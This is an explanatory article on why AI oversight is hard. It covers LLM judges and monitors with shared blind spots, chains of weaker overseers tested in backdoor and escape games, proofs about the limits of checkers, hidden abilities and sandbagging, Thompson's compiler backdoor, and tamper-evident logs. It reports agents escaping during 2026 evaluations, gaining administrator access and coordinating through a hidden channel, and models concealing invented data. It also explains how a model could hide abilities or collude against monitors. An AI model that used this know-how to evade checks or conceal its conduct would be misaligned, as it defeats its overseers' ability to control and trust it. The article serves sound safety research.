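where *r* is the correlation between the monitor's verdicts and the truth. With an *r* of 0.5, the company could check 150 patches instead of 200 and get an equally precise estimate.

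They then prove that *r*² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. So the company would still need at least half as many known answers as it would without the judge, however many verdicts it collected.

An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a judge grades its answers. If the judge is no better at grading than the model is at answering, it makes at least 100 mistakes. (This ignores a judge that is wrong so reliably that we could reverse its verdicts.) The mistakes do least harm if the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and also rejects 100 right ones. Even then, only half of its rejections are correct, and *r*² is 0.44.

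Good monitors can fall short of this standard when unsafe patches are rare. If 99 per cent of the agent's patches are safe, the monitor counts as more accurate than the agent only if it judges more than 99 per cent of them correctly. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of unsafe patches and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones would reduce the number of known answers the company needs by only about 5 per cent. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of safe patches instead, the reduction would be about 35 per cent.

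In experiments, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half, and only when the best judges graded much weaker models. A developer testing a new model may face the opposite case, where the model is better than any available judge.

Grading models without any known answers can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge that can answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly grades two better models by comparing their answers with its own. Both models get those 80 right. Of the other 20, model A gets 5 right and model B gets 15 right. The judge gives A 95 marks, because A shares its wrong answers on 15 questions, and gives B only 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no questions when the better models get right everything the judge gets right. Kim and colleagues saw a milder version in practice, with judges overrating models weaker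 than themselves and underrating stronger ones.

### Grading monitors against each other

If the company has no known answers, it might try to estimate each monitor's error rates from how often the monitors agree. Statisticians call this latent-class estimation because it assumes that every case belongs to a hidden class, here "bad" or "harmless". Dawid and Skene published a widely used version in 1979 for estimating the error rates of people who classify the same cases.

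Whether the method can work is partly a matter of counting. Three monitors that each flag a patch or leave it alone can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of the eight patterns add up to 1, so there are seven independent numbers to observe. There are also seven unknowns, namely the share of bad patches, three detection rates and three false alarm rates. Each pattern gives an equation. For example, if *p* is the share of bad patches and *d* and *f* are the detection and false alarm rates,

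share that all three flag = *pd₁d₂d₃* + (1 − *p*)*f₁f₂f₃*

Two monitors that each answer yes or no can produce only four combinations of answers. The frequencies of those combinations give three independent numbers, which are too few to estimate five unknowns (two error rates for each monitor and the rate of the behavior they are looking for). Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two medical tests can be enough if people apply both to two groups with different rates of disease. This gives six independent numbers for six unknowns, provided each test is equally accurate in both groups.

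The equations always have a second solution in which "bad" and "harmless" change places and every detection rate becomes a false alarm rate. To choose between them, the company has to assume that the monitors flag bad patches more often than harmless ones.

The method also needs the monitors' errors to be independent given the truth. Among bad patches, a miss by one monitor must not make a miss by another more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among harmless patches. This independence is why the equation can multiply the rates.

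Suppose 10 per cent of patches are bad, and three monitors all treat the same half of the bad patches exactly like harmless ones. Each monitor catches 90 per cent of the other half and has a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, so its real detection rate is 46 per cent. But the verdicts look exactly as they would if 5 per cent of patches were bad and each monitor caught 90 per cent of them, so the method would give those figures. Its estimate would be half the true share of bad patches and nearly twice the true detection rate, and collecting more verdicts wouldn't correct the mistake.

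With three monitors, solving the seven equations takes all the data, leaving none to test whether the errors are independent. A fourth monitor would allow that test, because it would give 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns. But if the fourth monitor shared the blind spot in the example, the test would not reveal it. The hidden classes would still fit the data perfectly, but one of them would be "bad patches of the kind these monitors can detect" rather than all bad patches.

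Jo and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pattern of agreement among models, some hidden variable makes their answers independent once we take it into account, as long as the variable can have enough different values. A good fit with enough hidden classes is therefore weak evidence that the classes are the right ones.

So the company can do without an answer key only by trusting an assumption about shared errors. The measurements above are good evidence against that assumption for language models. When Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy, they closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when they had access to the correct answers.

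### A bias that more comparisons can't reveal

A judge's bias can remain hidden even when the errors are independent. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that compare two answers and tend to prefer the more elaborate one. A common remedy is to include this preference in a statistical model, estimate it from the comparisons and subtract it. In simplified form, the model is

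log-odds that A beats B = (*θ*_A − *θ*_B) + *c*(*x*_A − *x*_B)

where *θ* is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, and *c* is the judge's bias. Suppose elaborate answers beat plain ones 73 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. They may be better by 1, with no bias, or the answers may be equally good and the bias may be 1. If we add any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract the same amount from *c*, every predicted verdict stays the same. More comparisons would measure the 73 per cent more precisely, but they would never show how to divide it between quality and bias.

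Statistical software will still produce an answer, because it starts from the assumption that quality is unrelated to elaboration. Xu and colleagues found that the correction helped when this was roughly true, but did harm on two benchmarks where it was false, because it removed real differences in quality.

They suggest two ways to get the missing information. The first is to obtain trusted labels for at least ten items and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. The second is to show the judge an elaborate and a plain version of the same content, so that any preference must be bias. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version every time. The company could run this test by attaching a long write-up and a short one to the same patch, without needing to know whether the patch was safe. But the test would reveal only the bias the company had thought to look for, and Xu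 and colleagues found that correcting for elaboration made no difference to the frontier judges in their study.

### Chains in which each model oversees a stronger one

As agents improve, the company's most trusted monitor may become much less capable than the agent. One proposal is for a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and oversees the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested scalable oversight and try to calculate how often it would succeed.

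They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, the system used in chess, and

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

where *H* and *G* are the ratings of the Houdini and the Guard in that game. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven. The oversight works only if the Guard wins at every step, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for the steps.

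Adding a step makes each step easier but creates another opportunity to fail. Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini.

| Number of steps | Chance that the Guard wins each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

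The chain works best here with four steps, and it still fails two times out of three. If the game gave Guards no advantage, a single step would work best, and it would succeed about 1 per cent of the time.

To get realistic numbers, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other and measured how ratings in each game rose with general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They calculated the success rate, with the best number of steps, for a final model 400 points above the first Guard.

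| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a secret opponent among them. | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer. | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program. | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company. | 9.4% |

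The result for Debate isn't meaningfully better than the others, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, the game closest to the login page, the Houdini had to write a program that passed its ordinary tests, gave a wrong output on an input the Houdini had chosen, and didn't look suspicious to the Guard. More capable Houdinis won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder for the Guards to spot.

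These percentages are projections, because Engels and colleagues measured single steps, not a whole chain. The Houdinis were also ordinary models instructed to misbehave, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. In the other direction, multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that failures in a real chain could compound. A blind spot shared by all the models could cause this. Copies of a model, or similar models, could also deliberately cooperate to hide something from the people who rely on them.

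The calculation also assumes that the first Guard is trustworthy, and that a model that loses to its Guard will be trustworthy as the Guard in the next game. Winning a game of Backdoor Code shows that the Guard caught one backdoor. The company would need separate evidence that the model that wrote the backdoor will honestly report the next one.

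## What has been proved about the limits of checkers

Engels and colleagues estimated that a chain of overseers would often fail. Others have tried to prove the stronger claim that no arrangement of overseers can give a complete guarantee. Some of their arguments come from logic and computer science and concern what a program or a proof system can establish. A newer argument starts from cases that an observer can't tell apart.

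### A proof system can't vouch for itself

The company with the login page might want a proof that its monitor is reliable, not just test results. The easiest monitor to reason about would be a program that accepts a claim only once it has a formal proof of it. Let S be the axioms and rules the program uses, and suppose they include ordinary arithmetic. S is consistent if it never proves a contradiction.

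Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that a consistent S can't prove its own consistency. Logicians write □*p* for "S proves *p*", ⊥ for a contradiction and ¬ for "not". In these symbols, a consistent S can't prove

¬□⊥

In 1955, Martin Löb proved a more general result. If S can prove "if S proves *p*, then *p* is true", then S can prove *p* itself:

□(□*p* → *p*) → □*p*

So unless S can prove *p*, it can't establish that its proof of *p* would be trustworthy. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If S could prove the seemingly harmless claim "if S proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. The paper also proves a version of the theorem for proofs of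 limited length, the only kind a real machine can search for.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves *p*, then *p* is true".
2. Add "*p* is false" to S as an extra axiom, and call the result T.
3. T can now prove that S doesn't prove *p*, since otherwise *p* would be true.
4. If S doesn't prove *p*, adding "*p* is false" can't produce a contradiction. T can prove this too, so T proves its own consistency.
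5. By Gödel's theorem, T must then be inconsistent.
6. Adding "*p* is false" to S therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that S proves *p*.

To prove its own general reliability, S would have to prove "if S proves *p*, then *p* is true" for every *p*. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every *p*, including the false ones.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, applies this to a machine that may act only on what it has proved in S. If a second machine that also reasons in S reports that it has proved some action safe, the first can't act on the report, even if it knows that the second reasons correctly in S. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line. The same limit applies to relying on its own proofs in general.

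A stronger system can prove that S is reliable. To build one, S₁, we add to S every statement of the form "if S proves *p*, then *p* is true" as new axioms. But S₁ can't prove its own reliability. For that we need S₂, which can't prove its own reliability either, and so on. None of these systems helps someone who doubts S, because each one assumes everything that S assumes and also that S is reliable.

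The theorems are less damaging than they may seem, because a system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent. Weaver also thinks the machines' difficulty would be easy to fix by changing the rules about when they may act, for example to accept a proof that a proof exists. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead describes a weaker logic of belief, in which an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it, and Löb's theorem no longer follows.

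A language model that reviews patches doesn't derive its verdicts from axioms. The company wants to know how often the model is right, and neither Gödel's theorem nor Löb's prevents the company from testing this.

### No program can judge every program

Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no single program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. So no program can read any patch and always decide correctly whether it could ever let one user into another's account.

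More exactly, let *φₓ* be the function that program *x* computes, and let *P* be the set of functions with the property. If *P* contains some computable functions but not all of them, no program can decide for every *x* whether *φₓ* is in *P*. The theorem applies to what programs do, not how they are written. It's still easy to check, for example, whether a patch is under 100 lines long.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, we can write a patch that runs it and then opens someone else's account. The patch is dangerous if and only if the program stops. A program that judged every patch correctly could therefore be used to decide which programs stop, so by Turing's result it cannot exist.

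Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a short program that nobody can currently classify as safe or unsafe. It checks each even number from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. Running the program for a million steps would reveal no problem even if it were unsafe, because no counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸.

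### Gumbau's tower of supervisors

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be the rule that turns a program *x* into its next version, Φ(*x*). Theorem 7 is that, for a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can decide for every *x* whether *x* and Φ(*x*) are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem by treating "keeps its safety status when rewritten" as a property of what a program computes.

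Theorem 8 applies this to AI systems that supervise one another. One supervisor checks the original AI, another checks that supervisor, and so on. The argument runs as follows:

1. A supervisor that examines only a fixed part of a system's behaviour will miss a change outside that part. An adequate supervisor of a general AI must therefore be a general AI too.
2. If the supervisor also rewrites itself, Theorem 7 applies to it. No algorithm can certify in advance that it will still supervise correctly after its next change.
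3. Adding a supervisor above it adds another system with the same problem.
4. In a finite tower, every certificate depends on the supervisor at the top, which nobody has certified. In an infinite tower, there is no level at which the problem goes away.

The ancient regress argument established only that some component has no monitor. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can give a lasting guarantee for that component, and that adding supervisors above it leaves the top supervisor without such a guarantee.

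### From all programs to one program

Step 2 doesn't follow from Theorem 7. Rice's theorem and Theorem 7 both rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. They don't show that we can't find the answer for a particular program, such as the supervisor at the top of the company's tower. A program that only prints "hello" will never open anyone's account, and we don't need a universal procedure to know that. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that it is possible to certify a fixed, finite system at a given moment, and that whether a particular deployed system will fail is an empirical question.

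The argument about supervisors also relies on an inference from Theorem 7 that doesn't hold for every rewrite the theorem covers. He infers that, even when we know a program has a property now, no algorithm can predict whether the program will keep it. In one of his own examples, the property is giving an answer for every input, and the rewrite leaves the program able to answer only for input 0. The theorem holds here because nobody can tell in general which programs had the property to begin with. But the prediction is easy, because a program that has the property always loses it. The inference is sound for some other rewrites, such as one that makes a program stop answering if a calculation specified by its own output ever finishes.

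The theorem also assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an adequate supervisor must be able to carry out any computation, but that doesn't mean it must rewrite itself. The second model in the example has fixed weights while it reads a patch. When its developer replaces it, the company can test the new version before using it.

### Accepting only what one can check

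In practice, engineers routinely verify particular programs. The Linux operating system, for instance, lets users add small programs to its core through a technology called eBPF, whose verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. The verifier also rejects some safe programs, but their authors can rewrite them in a form it accepts.

Pérez-Acle describes this solution in general terms. Let *O* be the programs that a gatekeeper must admit, *P* the programs that are safe, and *A* the programs it actually admits. It needs

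*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

which means that it admits everything it has to and nothing unsafe. The gatekeeper doesn't need to recognise every safe program, as long as it has a checkable rule that picks out a suitable *A*. For example, the company could merge an agent's patch automatically only if it changes nothing but the wording on the page.

A crude rule of this kind can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested one that rejects any program containing the forbidden instruction, even if the program could never reach it. Among very simple programs, the rule accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

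A time limit is another way to escape Rice's theorem. If a program can run for at most an hour, anyone can find out what it does by running it for an hour in isolation. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and always be faster than this. A program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that answers before the hour is up will be wrong about that program. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a similar result by Agarwal that checking an alignment property of simple neural networks over every input is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases.

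Such programs seem to be rare unless someone deliberately writes one. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught all of these. The count leaves out programs whose status he couldn't settle. He cautions that random programs don't show how often deployed agents would cause trouble. A coding agent trying to get a harmful patch past its monitor would look specifically for the rare cases.

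### Watching without predicting

The theorems about programs concern verdicts given before a program runs. A monitor that watches the program run has an easier job, because it can block a forbidden action when the program attempts it, without knowing beforehand whether it will. In the example, software in front of the company's database could refuse every request to open another user's account, whether or not anyone had proved Goldbach's conjecture.

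This depends on the monitor being able to recognise the forbidden action when it happens. Pérez-Acle contrasts a ban like this with the requirement that every customer eventually gets an answer. However long we watch, we can't establish that this requirement has been violated, because a waiting customer might still get an answer, or that it has been met, because there may always be another customer.

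Harm is often hard to recognise too, because it lies in an action's later effects. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2021 proof that no general procedure can decide, while a sufficiently powerful system is running, whether an action will cause harm. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a procedure that works for every case. A company can still forbid actions it knows to be dangerous, but it will miss harmful actions that aren't on its list.

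### Observers defined by what they can't tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, studies the limits of checkers by asking what an observer can find out if some inputs look the same to it. He uses no theory of computation.

Let *P*(*s*) be what an observer perceives when it receives the input *s*. Two inputs *s* and *s′* belong to the same group if *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s′*). The groups together form the observer's partition, which is a complete list of the distinctions it can draw. Mahran's main axiom is that an observer's behaviour depends on the input only through what it perceives:

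behaviour(*s*) = *E*(*P*(*s*))

where *E* is whatever turns a perception into a response. The observer must therefore respond in the same way to any two inputs in the same group. This covers every kind of response, including a verdict on a patch and a self-report.

Suppose a company's login page is safe if either the page or the database checks the user's permission. Each of them either checks or doesn't, so there are four possible cases.

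| Case | Permission step in the patch | Database checks permission | Accounts exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept | Yes | No |
| 2 | Kept | No | No |
| 3 | Removed | Yes | No |
| 4 | Removed | No | Yes |

A code monitor that reads the patch but not the database settings can't distinguish case 1 from case 2, or case 3 from case 4, so its partition is {1, 2} and {3, 4}. A copy of this monitor has the same partition, so the two together still can't distinguish case 3 from case 4.

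A database monitor reads the settings but not the patch, so its partition is {1, 3} and {2, 4}. With both the code monitor and the database monitor, the company can tell all four cases apart, because any two cases look different to at least one monitor.

Only case 4 exposes accounts, and neither monitor can identify it alone, so the company has to combine their reports. If it blocked the patch whenever either monitor detected a missing check, it would also block cases 2 and 3.

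### Why a self-report can't reveal a blind spot

Suppose the company asks the code monitor whether it is missing anything important. The answer depends only on the monitor's input, which is the same in cases 3 and 4. The answer must therefore be the same in both, so it can't alert the company to the one case where the database settings matter.

If someone has told the monitor that it never sees the database, it might correctly say so, but it would give the same reply in all four cases. Mahran concludes that an observer can learn about a blind spot only from someone who can tell apart the inputs that the observer confuses. His result applies when the observer receives the inputs separately, because showing it both together creates a new input, which it may perceive differently.

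Dishonest self-reports are a separate problem. If a model claims to see a difference that it can't see, the company can expose the false claim by testing the model on both cases. But a model that does see the difference can deny it and respond to both cases in the same way, and then no test of its behaviour will disprove the denial.

### A floor but no ceiling

The same reasoning shows what a test can establish. In one possible test, the code monitor would grade other models, which must report whether each patch kept the permission step.

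A model that receives only the database settings can't distinguish case 1 from case 3, so it gives the same reply to both. The correct replies are different, so it must fail one of them. If it guesses at random instead, it passes both with a probability of at most 1/4. If the grader presents the pair *m* times, the probability of passing every time is at most 4⁻ᵐ, which is less than one in a million after ten rounds.

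A model that sees both the patch and the database settings can pass every time. It can also ignore the settings and reply exactly as a model that sees only the patch would. Passing the test therefore shows that a model can tell at least as much as the grader can about these cases, but it doesn't rule out that the model can tell more. Mahran's general result has the same form, in that a test can show that a model is able to draw certain distinctions, but never that it is unable to draw others.

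The limits of behavioural tests matter most when a developer wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that has the ability may behave exactly like one that doesn't, and then no test of its behaviour can distinguish them. Mahran concludes that any safety argument that relies on behaviour alone to show an ability is missing must assume the model is cooperating. He proves only that a perfect imitation is possible. To produce one, a real model would have to know how the weaker model behaves and be able to reproduce that behaviour.

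Treating poor results as a sign of concealment would make the problem worse, because honest models that lack the ability would fail and come under suspicion, while a model that had hidden its extra ability by copying the grader's distinctions would pass.

The result doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model or change it. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues, who told models to underperform and then added random noise to their weights. Scores went up significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. Reading activations can also reveal a distinction a model is hiding. But a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove the distinction is absent, unless the probe captures everything in the activations it reads.

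### When another monitor helps

A group of monitors can tell two inputs apart if any one of them can. A new monitor therefore adds to what the group can distinguish only if it can tell apart at least one pair of inputs that none of the others can. The database monitor does this for cases 3 and 4, but a second code monitor doesn't.

This is consistent with the measurements of shared errors but is a different claim. A second copy of a monitor can still be useful if each copy makes occasional random mistakes, because the company can average their verdicts. Mahran leaves averaging out of his theory. A monitor can also satisfy his condition by drawing a new but useless distinction, such as between patches written on Mondays and those written on Tuesdays, which wouldn't make the login page any safer.

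It also matters where a new distinction comes from. Suppose the company replaces the database monitor with a statement from the coding agent about the database settings. In case 4, the agent can falsely claim that the database checks permission, and the company will think it is in case 3. The code monitor can't expose the false claim, because it can't distinguish case 3 from case 4. But the agent can't hide the removal of the permission step, because the code monitor detects that directly.

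Mahran proves that a model that controls one source of information can hide exactly the differences that no other source reveals. This holds as long as the other sources stay accurate and the company checks that all the sources are consistent.

### What counts as seeing a difference

Applying this theory to language models raises a serious difficulty. Mahran counts a model as telling two inputs apart if it can respond to them differently in any way, including by copying them out. A language model can usually repeat a patch word for word, both with the permission step and without it, so it distinguishes the two versions in Mahran's sense even if it does not identify the difference as important.

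Mahran acknowledges that the ability to draw a distinction is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient. If a model sees the whole patch and still misses the hole, he would call that a failure of competence, which his theorems mostly don't cover.

In most of the errors in the experiments on judges and monitors, the models seem to have had the relevant text and misjudged it. The theory is more useful for information a monitor never receives, such as database settings or the agent's reasoning trace. It gives a company good reason to ask what information each monitor can access before adding another, but it can't replace measuring how well the monitors use that information.

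### The regress of evaluators

Mahran applies the same reasoning to the evaluator. The code monitor's grades are useful only if the monitor can draw the distinctions that matter. To certify that it can, the company would need another evaluator that draws further distinctions, and would then have to ask whether that evaluator draws enough of them.

With four cases, the series of evaluators must end, because no evaluator can do better than telling all four apart. Mahran objects that nobody has certified any of the evaluators, including the last. The code monitor can't certify the database monitor above it. If the database monitor gives different replies to cases 3 and 4, the code monitor may learn that the cases differ, but it can't tell which reply is right.

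The regress assumes as an axiom that an observer's behaviour depends only on what it perceives. This excludes monitors that remember earlier cases and requires counting random choices as part of the input, but the axiom is otherwise not very demanding. The regress also needs a more controversial assumption, that any standard for judging an evaluator must itself be some observer's perception.

The company can give the same reply it could give the sceptic who asked who checked the test. A programmer who creates case 4 herself and confirms it by opening another user's account knows the right verdict. Mahran would count her as a sharper observer of this case than the code monitor. She is sharper only because she made the case, and may be no better than the monitor at judging patches in general.

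So the company can find out whether its monitor recognises case 4 without an endless supply of sharper evaluators. Planted cases won't help with unknown ways of exposing an account, because nobody can build test cases for them.

Gumbau Mezquita's and Mahran's papers are both preprints by a single author, and neither seems to have received a detailed published response.

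## What can serve as the last check

Whatever the company with the login page does, some component will run with nothing checking it. Engineers who build secure computers have accepted this since the early 1970s. They make the unchecked component simple enough for people to establish in advance what it will do, and they try to ensure that nothing can change or bypass it.

### Anderson's reference monitor

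In 1972, James Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to be able to share a computer. The study describes a reference monitor. Whenever a program asks to read or change a file, the reference monitor checks whether the program's user has permission, then allows or refuses the request. Anderson set three requirements for a mechanism that does this job.

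| Requirement | What it means | How the company could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | The programs it controls can't alter it. | The coding agent can edit the list of permissions. |
| Always invoked | No request can get around it. | An old administration page reads accounts straight from the database. |
| Small enough to analyse | People can analyse and test it completely. | The company leaves each decision to a language model. |

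The size requirement makes it reasonable to leave the mechanism unmonitored, because if engineers have examined everything a short program can do, a second program watching it would add little. The other two requirements ensure that the program they examined is the one still running and that it handles every request.

The requirement that the last check be small is strict. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and in 2009 its developers published a proof that the code does what its specification requires. The proof and the tools for it took about 20 person-years. Nobody can analyse the billions of weights in a language model that way, so a second model that reviews patches can't meet the size requirement.

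It could still be tamper-proof and always invoked, but developers don't always manage even that. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were off during the July 2026 evaluations in which its agents escaped. OpenAI has since built a stop control closer to Anderson's idea. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, the control can halt a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It sits in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch. The control can be this simple because someone else has to decide when to use it.

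### The small kernel of a proof checker

Proof-checking software can depend on a small unmonitored part to check every proof. HOL Light, a program that mathematicians and engineers use to check proofs, has a kernel of about 400 lines. The rest of the program may search for proofs in any way, but only the kernel can create a theorem, using ten basic rules. One rule takes the theorems that *p* equals *q* and that *p* is true, and produces the theorem that *q* is true. Every proof, however long, has to reach the kernel as a series of such steps.

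Proof steps can come from any source, even a language model that is usually wrong. Bad suggestions waste time, but they can't produce a false theorem if the kernel, the program that checks each step, is correct. The user has to trust only the kernel and whatever runs it, including the programming language and the hardware.

Researchers have verified kernels too. In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light to check a detailed model of HOL Light's own kernel. Because of Gödel's theorem, he couldn't prove the full system consistent from its own axioms, so he proved the consistency of a version with one axiom missing and used a stronger system to prove it for the full version. Jared Davis and Magnus Myreen later used another checker, HOL4, to verify Milawa, a proof checker with a kernel of about 2,000 lines. Their proof extended to the machine code that runs Milawa.

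Their result moves some of the trust to HOL4, which may have faults of its own. But a fault in HOL4 wouldn't by itself make Milawa accept a false theorem. Milawa would also have to contain a fault that HOL4 had wrongly ruled out.

A kernel certifies only that a theorem follows from the axioms and definitions someone gave it. Suppose the company's agent proves that the login page never exposes an account, assuming that the database always checks permissions. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but if the real database didn't check permissions, the page could still expose every account.

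### Thompson's compiler

Even a program that people have read line by line may not do what they expect, because computers don't run the text that programmers write. A compiler first translates this text, the source code, into machine code. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could hide a backdoor that appears in no source code:

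1. Alter the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. Add another alteration, so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both alterations into the result.
3. Compile this source code with an ordinary compiler, and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both alterations from the source code.

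The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who compiles the clean compiler source has to use the official compiler, which puts both alterations back, so neither reading the source code more carefully nor recompiling it will help.

### Wheeler's double compilation

David Wheeler's answer, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, uses a second compiler from an independent source. Call the suspect compiler A and its source code *s*. The method starts by confirming that A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles *s*. It then continues as follows:

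1. Compile *s* with the independent compiler, B. Call the result A₁.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with A₁. Call the result A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with A, bit by bit.

A₁ will usually look quite different from A, because B translates source code into machine code in its own way. But if A and A₁ are both faithful translations of *s*, they must produce the same output from the same input. Compiling *s* with A produces A, and compiling *s* with A₁ produces A₂, so A₂ and A should be identical.

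Suppose A contains Thompson's alterations. B has no instructions for inserting them, so neither A₁ nor A₂ contains them. The comparison then shows a mismatch, which exposes the alterations.

B only has to translate *s* correctly. It may be slow, produce inefficient machine code, or even contain a backdoor aimed at some other program. If B contains an alteration that affects *s* and doesn't match one in the compiler being tested, the comparison will normally fail, and somebody will investigate. To pass the test, an attacker would have to plant matching alterations in both compilers. Wheeler applied the method to the widely used compiler GCC, using an Intel compiler as B.

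A match shows that A is a faithful translation of its source code. People still have to read the source code to find out whether it is harmless. The test also gives false alarms if a compiler's output varies for harmless reasons, such as containing a timestamp.

### What carries over to language models

The company can use Wheeler's idea directly on its own software. After engineers approve the source code, the company can recompile it on a separate machine that the agent can't reach and compare the result with the version about to go live. An agent with access to the main build machine then couldn't add a backdoor that no reviewer had a chance to see.

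Wheeler's comparison can't be applied to the reviews in the same way, because it relies on there being exactly one right output. Two honest models may write different reviews of the same patch, and two models that share errors may agree that a bad patch is safe.

Thompson's trick may also have a counterpart in training. A misaligned model that writes training data for its successor, or grades the successor's answers, could pass on its faults without anyone intending it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on guidelines that OpenAI issued in September 2026, includes a recommendation that developers be able to trace everything they used a model for, including data generation and grading, so that they can undo the effects if it turns out to be misaligned. Tracing helps once the fault is found, but nobody can find it by retraining the successor with another grader and comparing the weights,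 because the weights would differ even if both graders were sound.

Wheeler's standard for the second check does carry over. That check doesn't have to be more trustworthy than the thing it checks, as long as it's unlikely to have the same fault. No program can correctly decide for every patch whether it is harmful, so the company has to look for checks that establish something narrower.

### Running the patch

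Running a test shows what a program did with particular inputs. If an engineer logs in to one account and opens another, the patch is bad, regardless of what the agent or the second model reported.

The company learns less if the attempt fails. If the test always uses accounts 17 and 18, a patch that keeps the permission step for only those two accounts would pass. Choosing new accounts for every run would prevent this, but the test would still miss a security flaw in any part of the page it never opens. The result also applies only to the system on which the test ran, whose database settings may differ from those of the live system.

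The company should run the tests itself, from files that the agent can't edit, because an agent's statement that the tests passed is only a self-report. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. OpenAI found that models often followed such instructions to hide mistakes.

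### Records that the agent can't rewrite

A log can show what an agent did, provided the agent can't change it afterwards. Diario TI reports that the agents in the July incident eventually gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Administrators can often edit or delete logs on the machines they control. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

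Another method is to make changes detectable. A standard function *H* turns any record into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one. A simple log links the fingerprints together:

*fₙ* = *H*(*fₙ₋₁*, *rₙ*)

where *rₙ* is the newest record, *fₙ₋₁* the previous fingerprint and *fₙ* the new one. If someone alters record 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one.

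A person who controls the whole log could change a record and then recalculate all the fingerprints. Somebody outside the company can guard against this by keeping a copy of, say, fingerprint 50, which the altered log will no longer match. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial product that uses separately run witnesses in this way. The product logs what a gateway between agents and other software allowed and refused. The description comes from the vendor's announcement, not an independent test.

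Such a log proves that nobody has rewritten the history since a witness last saw it, but not that the records were true or complete to begin with. The July agents coordinated through a message board that they improvised inside a package manager, which is software for distributing code. A log of the usual channels could be intact and still omit something like this. Someone also has to read the log and judge whether the agent should have done what it records, such as opening 400 accounts on Tuesday.

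### Planted cases with known answers

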